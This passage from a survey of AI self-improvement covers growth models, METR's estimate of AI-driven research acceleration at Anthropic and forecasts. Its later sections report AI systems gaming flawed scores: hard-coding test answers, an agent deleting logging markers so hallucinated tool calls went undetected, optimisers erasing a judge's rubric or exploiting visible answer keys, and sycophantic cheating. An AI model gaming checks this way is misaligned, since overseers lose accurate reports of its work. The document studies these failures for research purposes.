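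Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that researchers could work around the shortage of computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With abundant AI labour, researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop the experiment once the result is clear. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their progress by only 40 percent.

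These workarounds depend on small experiments remaining informative. If the best model is far larger than today's, an experiment on a model the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about it, and useful experiments would have to grow in size as fast as the software improves. This is the assumption behind the model in which σ is near 0.

Training itself also uses computing power, and some algorithms may pay off only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

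capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power for training, and min picks the smaller of the two. If T stays at 100, capability can never exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become. Past progress does seem to have favoured large training runs. But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large runs because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they might find algorithms that make better use of small runs.

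The supply of chips and data is unlikely to stay fixed, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more of both. These economic loops could make capability grow faster and faster even where software alone could not, but they are slower because someone has to build the chips and the data centres.

### Do training and checking take too long?

Training a leading model can take months, so a new algorithm may have to wait for the next training run. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. If the first run took two months and each later run took 75 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. At 90 percent, they would fit into 20 months. These figures assume that runs can keep getting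 shorter without limit, so they are better evidence that retraining causes delay than of exactly how long progress would take. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining time to their simulations, the results barely changed.

Testing could be a more persistent obstacle. Suppose an engineer needs eight days to devise a change to the coding assistant and the tests take two. An AI that devised changes instantly would cut the cycle from ten days to two, but to shorten it further, the AI would have to speed up the tests.

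Some changes are also much easier to check than others. A program can time a faster piece of chip code in moments, but testing a new model architecture may require a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to improve some parts of model development much faster than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the slowly improving parts limit further progress. If two parts of a training run each account for half its cost, making one of them 100 times cheaper only about halves the total cost.

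The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, because results there are easy to check, but not at most other work. The feedback loop depends only on skill at optimisation, so it could continue while the wider economy changed little. But such a system might discover a way to learn from far less data, which would carry over to many other fields.

Pausing for people to check a new system would also lengthen the cycle. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses development to understand the system, test its safety or assess the legal risks.

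### Estimates of the key numbers

Davidson and Houlden combine the parameters into r = αλ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. (This 1.2 already allows for fixed computing power. In the worked example above, 1.2 was the value of λ/β, before that allowance.)

Davidson and Houlden base the estimate on work by the research group Epoch AI on image-recognition software, and adjust it for a world in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

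| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Add: efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add: gains from prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning | 4 |
| Subtract: no growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Subtract: no larger hardware that opens up new ideas | 1.7 |
| Subtract: returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

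The first figure is uncertain, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and there is less evidence for the later steps. Leaving out only the second step would lower the final figure to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden account for this uncertainty by letting the starting value of r range from 0.4 to 3.6, distributed so that r is as likely to start between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This gives about a 60 percent chance that r starts above 1. Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

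Even if r starts at 1.2, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software, so r would drop below 1, and the acceleration would end, only a sixth of the way there. They put those limits at 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can replace all human researchers at a company. They base this range partly on a comparison with the efficiency of human learning and, they say, partly on guesswork.

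Davidson and Houlden still give a roughly 60 percent chance that such an AI would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one, and a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Much of this speed-up comes from a one-off jump. They imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and estimate that software progress would immediately become about eight times faster. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so eight years of software progress equals four years of overall progress. A steady eightfold pace would therefore produce more than three years of overall progress in one year, without any acceleration after the jump.

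Progress can be fast at first even if it later slows down. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. They put the chance of a real software explosion, with fixed hardware and no human intervention, at 30 to 60 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop from more recent data, including results from 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort had both roughly tripled each year, and that tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point improvement in AI would have to triple research effort without any extra people or chips. They estimate that this requires each point to increase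 research effort by about 15 percent.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, over a period in which its models gained 16 points. That works out at 9 percent per point, so a gain of seven points would not quite double research effort. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff were estimating their own productivity. However, the 9 percent is an average over the period, and the effect per point appears to be rising.

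The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, each unit of effort produces less progress and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR (2026), a group that evaluates leading AI models, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration very loose. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the speed of algorithmic research, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An average over 16 points gives only weak evidence on the separate question of how much AI has sped up research so far.

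### A system that can change only its prompt

GEPA and ACE do not meet the condition because their optimisers never change, so R does not rise with S. Their progress slows as the easy improvements run out.

A system could also rewrite the prompt of its own optimiser, as Promptbreeder did. R could then rise with S, and two of the objections would be weaker, because the system needs no training run and each test takes relatively little compute. If each new prompt also made the optimiser sufficiently better at writing the next one, the gains would accelerate for a while.

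They could not do so for long, because a frozen model limits what any practical prompt can achieve. Suppose the best possible prompt would double the system's performance, in the sense used for S, and r starts at 1.2. If r falls steadily to zero on the way to that limit, as Davidson and Houlden assume for software in general, it drops below 1 after a gain of only 12 percent. The remaining gains would come more and more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about chip code, which can at most double in efficiency if it already runs at 50 percent.

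If a task's starting prompt is poor, the true limit may be much higher than a doubling, as GEPA's gains on document search suggest. But a higher limit only postpones the slowdown. To keep accelerating, the system would need to raise the limit, for example by building new tools or training a better model. If an improved prompt helps an agent do either, the prompt is part of a larger loop, and the condition has to hold for that whole loop.

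## How much has self-improvement sped up AI progress so far?

The evidence comes from two settings. In closed experiments, an agent improves a small system on fixed tasks, and researchers can measure every round. In AI companies, people and models build the next model together. Only the companies' work is large enough to change the pace of AI as a whole, but outsiders see little of it, and the models' contribution is hard to isolate because staff, chips and methods all change at the same time.

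### Closed loops

Gains in closed loops tend to shrink or stop within a few rounds. MetaRSI's gains shrank, SELFWRITE's stopped in its fifth generation, and the agents working on NanoGPT nearly stopped improving. Some of the improvement carries over to new tasks, as it did for AIDE²'s final agent and the two open models with evolved scaffolds.

*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on choosing the data for a model's further training, a job closer to what AI companies do. The agent starts with a small open model and five subjects: mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science. In each of five rounds, it searches the public library Hugging Face for datasets, picks examples, trains the model on them and checks its score on a practice test in each subject. After the last round, the researchers score the models on a second set of tests that the agent never sees.

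In one experiment, three agents each tried to improve three base models with 3 to 7 billion weights. For each run, the model from the round with the best practice score was compared with the starting model on unseen tests. Claude Code with Opus 5 raised the average score by 2.3 points and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 0.6, while CheetahClaw, an agent running on a DeepSeek model, lowered it by 0.3. In seven of the nine combinations, the best round was not the last. Claude Code's final-round models were only about 1.0 points better than the starting models, so its later rounds undid more than half of the improvement.

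The gain was also uneven. About three-quarters of Claude Code's total gain came from one base model, Ministral 3B, whose medicine score rose from 23.7 to 38.5 percent. Before training, that model often failed to end its answers, so part of the rise probably came from fixing the output format, as in the Hyperagents experiments. In mathematics, all three of Claude Code's final models scored below their starting models. The unseen tests closely resembled the practice tests, and for every subject except code they were different questions from the same benchmark, so they are weak evidence about transfer to other kinds of work.

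The scaffold made a large difference here too. When Wang and colleagues kept the agent's model the same and changed only its scaffold, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points. None of these runs was recursive, because the small model being trained chose none of the data.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports two closed experiments with much larger numbers. In the first, Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Because every model starts from the same code, the comparison resembles a swap test and is good evidence that the later models are better at this kind of work. But the size of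 the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns readers not to treat it as a speed-up of real training.

In the second experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. An AI company needs findings that hold at that size, so a loop that works only on small models would do little to speed up its progress.

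### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence about a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

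The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the company's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

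A single jump in progress need not repeat, so the shape of the curve matters as well as its average slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models in METR's data make that reading hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. There are too few models to tell which description is right.

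AI progress can accelerate without AI causing it. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four capability measures sped up at about the time developers turned to heavier reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, a change in how people trained models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

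Readers cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not public, and it said this material could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

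Some facts make the finding more credible. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are unlikely to have simply found what they were looking for. Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

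### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that speedup. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps, each with its own assumption.

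1. **Better algorithms supply all the extra speed.** Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, one unit a year. To double the total while compute still adds one unit, algorithms must add three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.
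2. **Labour and computing power matter equally in research.** This is the formula R = L^α × C^(1−α) from the growth model, with α = 0.5. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. **Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps 10 times and calls it very uncertain.

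The answer is very sensitive to the first number because the second step involves squaring. The table applies the first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration and that algorithms previously supplied half of the progress.

| Acceleration of overall progress | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed if α = 1/2 | Labour needed if α = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
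| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 2.8 | 4.6 | 21 | 9.9 |

If AI caused only 80 percent of the 1.9-fold acceleration, the 7.8 in the third row drops to about 6. METR's evidence is therefore compatible with a boost to researchers' work anywhere from small to twentyfold, and "tenfold" is a central guess within that range.

The second step also assumes that extra thinking can partly replace experiments, since otherwise added labour could not have sped up progress. So if METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, its finding is evidence against the most pessimistic view of the computing bottleneck, that labour is useless without more chips.

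Cotra compares tenfold labour to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a fourfold speed-up of this kind as one where a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have its staff do four hours of work in every hour. Redwood thought in April that even a fourfold speed-up was very unlikely.

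Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is close to the calculated figure. This is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for this reason, and also for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

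### What Anthropic's own figures measure

Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Lines of code are a weak measure of progress. A model can write 200 lines where an engineer would have written 50, and the count goes up although the program does nothing more. When code takes less effort to produce, people also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes may be useful, but they were evidently not urgent, and they do not show that the next model arrived any sooner. Anthropic itself says the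 eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The fourfold productivity gain used earlier to estimate the strength of the loop came from a March poll of 130 research staff, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

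On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. However, another Claude model judged success, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck.

### What pretraining loss adds

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining loss figures, partly to help developers agree on when to slow down. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss has an advantage over benchmarks because models are nowhere near a perfect score on it.

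*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from OpenAI's own code. The loss, expressed as usual as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown instead.

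We would expect a sudden change in slope if AI had begun to find better training methods, but OpenAI catching up on delayed pretraining could also explain it. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president described Spud, the model released around the time of the change, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied that backlog of human research and used chips it already had. If so, the steep part of the curve is temporary, and AI need not have contributed to it. The loss data alone cannot rule out this explanation.

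Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. That stage can matter a great deal. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

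The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, since a sevenfold change in the slope of OpenAI's loss did not produce anything like a sevenfold change in measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note on why the loss breaks its trend while two general capability indices do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

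### Real research work

Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, which much of AI research lacks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

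Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of Epoch's standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models with similar index scores can differ that much at real work, a change in the index is only a rough guide to a change in research ability. METR's main estimate depends on a version of the same index, and METR says the index's link to broader abilities is uncertain.

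Benchmarks also suggest that models can complete much longer tasks than company data show. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that on METR's mostly software-related tasks, the length of task that a model completes half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours of skilled human work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such trends with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark trend implies tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured for the same models, and 41 times as long as those Google measured.

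Naam acknowledges several objections. Staff sometimes ask for the impossible, which lowers a model's success rate on real requests but not on a benchmark. Anthropic may also be well ahead of the other two companies, and it has not published comparable data. Still, these objections would have to explain a very large difference, and Epoch's grading supports the same conclusion.

### Who chooses the direction?

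One reading is that AI is getting closer to improving itself, because each Claude model does more of the work of building the next and research has sped up as a result. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The competing reading is that people still make the important choices, and AI carries them out faster.

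Anthropic tested Claude's judgement using records of real research sessions. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. A second model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time. The models are getting better at catching mistakes, but they can't yet replace a good researcher's judgement.

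METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. AI can double the pace of research while people choose every direction, because most of the hours go into writing code and running experiments. Anthropic suggests that setting direction may take only a single-digit percentage of the work. If it took 5 percent and AI did the rest instantly, the human share would limit research to 20 times its current pace, and waiting for experiments would lower that limit.

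AI has very probably sped up research at Anthropic, perhaps enough to double its progress on well-specified tasks, though people still direct that research. It is much less clear whether this faster research is producing AI that speeds up research further. METR compared one period with another, but nobody has compared how much successive models speed up the whole research process with the same staff and chips.

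### Forecasts

Most current forecasts extend the recent acceleration. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. As recently as February, Kwa described a simple model for METR in which 99 percent of AI research is automated around 2032.

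In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts much earlier. Its forecasters all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress by a substantial amount. Previously, the earliest of their individual forecasts gave such AI only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast is only as reliable as that estimate and the assumption that the speed-up will continue to grow.

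## What happens when a system optimises against a flawed score?

An improvement loop keeps whatever its evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator overrates some kind of bad answer, the loop will tend to keep changes that produce more of it. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. The proxy reward (the score being optimised) rises because the system exploits a flaw in it, while the true reward (what the designers want) stays flat or falls.

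### Why a search finds the evaluator's mistakes

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* works through an example with five possible outputs. For the coding assistant, these could be five kinds of repair.

| Repair | How often the model writes it | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing that matters | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes part of the bug | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fixes the bug properly | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
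| Fixes only the cases in the tests | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Hard-codes the answers to the tests | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

This evaluator looks good because it ranks the three common repairs correctly, and its large errors are all on repairs that make up 4 percent of the model's output. A random sample of 25 repairs would include, on average, one of these rare repairs.

Suppose the scaffold collects several repairs for each bug and submits the one with the highest score. The average results follow exactly from the table.

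| Repairs to choose from | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Choosing from eight repairs more than doubles the true reward, but choosing from 256 makes the assistant worse than it was with no choice at all, even though the score keeps rising as the number of repairs grows. A single hard-coded repair among the 256 is enough to take the top score and be chosen, and the chance of getting at least one is 72 percent.

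Picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the evaluator overrates, so its errors do not cancel out as they might in an average over many answers. An error matters only if it changes the ranking, so an evaluator that scored every repair 0.2 too high would still pick the right one.

Even a small search can be unsafe. The paper's second evaluator gives 0.90 to the most common output, which is worthless, so the true reward falls from the start. The paper also includes a tightly restricted method as a stand-in for prompt optimisation. With the first evaluator, the restriction helped because it kept the method from concentrating on the hard-coded repair, and the method finished with a true reward of 0.60. With the second, it finished with a score of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04.

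### Overoptimisation curves and what came after

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the true reward, and they trained smaller models on its labels to serve as proxies. For picking the best of n answers, the gain in true reward followed the curve

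gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone by d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d). Larger proxies reached higher peaks.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites later work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), which found that the rise and fall is one of four possible patterns. Under other conditions, they found steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement.

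Two papers from 2024 showed that a model can exploit a score without any change to its weights. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues had an agent rewrite its own social media posts to attract more engagement, and the posts became both more engaging and more toxic. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues had a model revise essays using feedback from a model judge, and the judge's scores diverged from those of human readers.

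In the more recent *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless cheating in low-stakes tasks. The models went on to cheat in new ways, and in some cases their behaviour became more broadly misaligned. If the same holds for self-improving systems, a system that trains on its own high-scoring output could learn other bad behaviour besides the cheating its evaluator missed.

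### A judge that rewarded the right words

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running prompt optimisers on commercial work, mostly reviewing contracts and other legal documents. In one case, an agent had to find defective clauses and explain the defects. A judge model compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser revised the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

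The mechanism is convincing, but the size of the jump is uncertain. The test sets that scored explanations separately had at most 19 cases. No single total of 19 or fewer gives both percentages, so the two rates apparently count different cases. Wahi also gives no figures for precision.

Other failures in the same loops did not depend on a judge's taste:

- **A deleted rubric.** One optimiser was revising the judge's own prompt, to bring its ratings of code closer to human ones. It replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the surrounding program filled in 3 out of 5 everywhere. That happened to be closer to the human average, and the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught it.
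- **A wrong label.** A data bug had marked an agreement without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission and lost points for it, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from its prompt.
- **A visible answer key.** Agents with access to files found stored results that included the expected answers, and they passed all 47 cases in one test set. Without that access, the same prompt passed 68.1 percent. The cheating came to light because one case was impossible to pass honestly: its answer key treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation.

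The wrong label shows that a loop can do damage even when the optimiser uses no tricks to raise its score. In a one-off measurement, that label would have lowered one test result by one point, but optimising against it produced an agent that no longer checked for tax clauses.

### Changing what the evaluator reads

None of the self-modifying systems described earlier can edit its own scoring, but the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) shows that this is not enough to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its score. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text. In one case it reported that a set of tests had passed when it had not run anything. Zhang and colleagues set the DGM to work on this problem, scoring its agents on how well they avoided such hallucinations.

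The check relied on markers that the agent's code wrote into its log to show tool use. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check could then no longer detect the imaginary tool calls, and the agent's score rose even though it had not become more honest.

The agent left the scoring function unchanged but altered the evidence the function relied on, which was part of the code the agent could edit. This kind of cheating can spread because the DGM favours high scorers as parents, and their descendants would inherit code that the check cannot inspect. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour in their own agents and kept a record of every code change.

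### Which evaluators are hardest to fool?

Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers ranks evaluators by how strongly they verify results. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, are at the top, and a model's opinion of its own work is at the bottom. By this standard, Absolute Zero ranks high because it runs each practice program to get the correct answer. The DGM's test suites are weaker, since tests cover only part of what a program should do, and a judge model is weaker still.

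According to the survey, gains are stronger where verification is stronger. Inflated scores can't explain this pattern, because weak evaluators should inflate scores most. But better verification is probably not the only reason, since tasks with strong verifiers, mainly mathematics and programming, also tend to have precise answers and plenty of practice material.

A mechanical check can still be weak. The DGM's hallucination check was ordinary code, and so was the program that filled in the missing ratings for Wahi's judge. Even a proof checker guarantees only the statement it was given, so a valid proof is no use if someone wrote down the wrong statement.

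Many jobs have no strong verifier, so the obvious remedy is to improve the judge. Wahi tried this with the judge that rated code, which was consistently too generous. For example, it gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program with a memory leak that would eventually crash it, while a human expert gave it 1. Four rounds of changes to the rubric brought no improvement. Exact agreement with the reference ratings rose to 51.9 percent when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, from 42.6 in the previous round and 46.3 at the start. That is 28 matches out of 54 programs, compared with 23 and 25, so the difference could easily be chance. A model had also supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 programs. The average error fell from 0.67 at the start to 0.57, so the change may well have helped, but the experiment is too small to settle it.

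In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolve the metric itself. Their search combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault, until the combination agrees with a reference set of ten items. They check the result against a separate reference set that the search never uses. People can inspect a metric built this way, unlike a judge model's verdict. However, the search is also optimising against a flawed score, namely agreement with ten examples.

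### Prompts that state the cheat

If flawed scores are hard to avoid, it would help to see what a system has learned from them. Biddulph and Carroll built three environments, each with a deliberate flaw, to test whether an optimised prompt reveals cheating that a trained model's reasoning leaves out.

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark of general knowledge. Half of them contain a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a black square beside it. For these questions, the proxy reward goes to the hinted answer. The true reward always goes to the correct one.
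- **Targeted Sycophancy** has simulated users who ask whether a delusional idea is true. Notes on past conversations reveal whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. The proxy reward pays for agreeing with trusting users and for sensible replies to sceptical ones. The true reward pays for sensible replies to everyone.
- **Word Chain** asks the model to link two words through common phrases, then to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The judge reads the list, so admitting a flaw costs points. The true reward averages two scores: the quality of the chain, judged without the commentary, and whether the self-criticism is genuine.

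In each environment, GEPA optimised the prompt of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. For comparison, reinforcement learning trained the same model's weights. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took turns as GEPA's optimiser. They seemed to avoid suggesting cheating, so most runs included an explicit instruction to look for it. The table shows the highest-scoring prompts, all from runs with that instruction. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the last column covers only the cases where cheating was possible.

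| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (six kinds of hint) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 94 to 100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

With the prompt for the black-square hints, the model followed every incorrect hint, so it got half of all the questions wrong. Its true reward of 0.39 means it still answered about 78 percent of the other half correctly. A prompt can therefore make a model both cheat and do honest work within the same task, depending on which scores higher.

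These are the best prompts rather than typical ones. In Word Chain, the optimised prompts led to cheating in 47 percent of cases on average. Reinforcement learning was the stronger optimiser, and in two of the three environments no prompt fully matched the proxy reward it achieved. In Targeted Sycophancy, every evaluated version of the trained model cheated at least 20 percent of the time.

### How often the text admitted it

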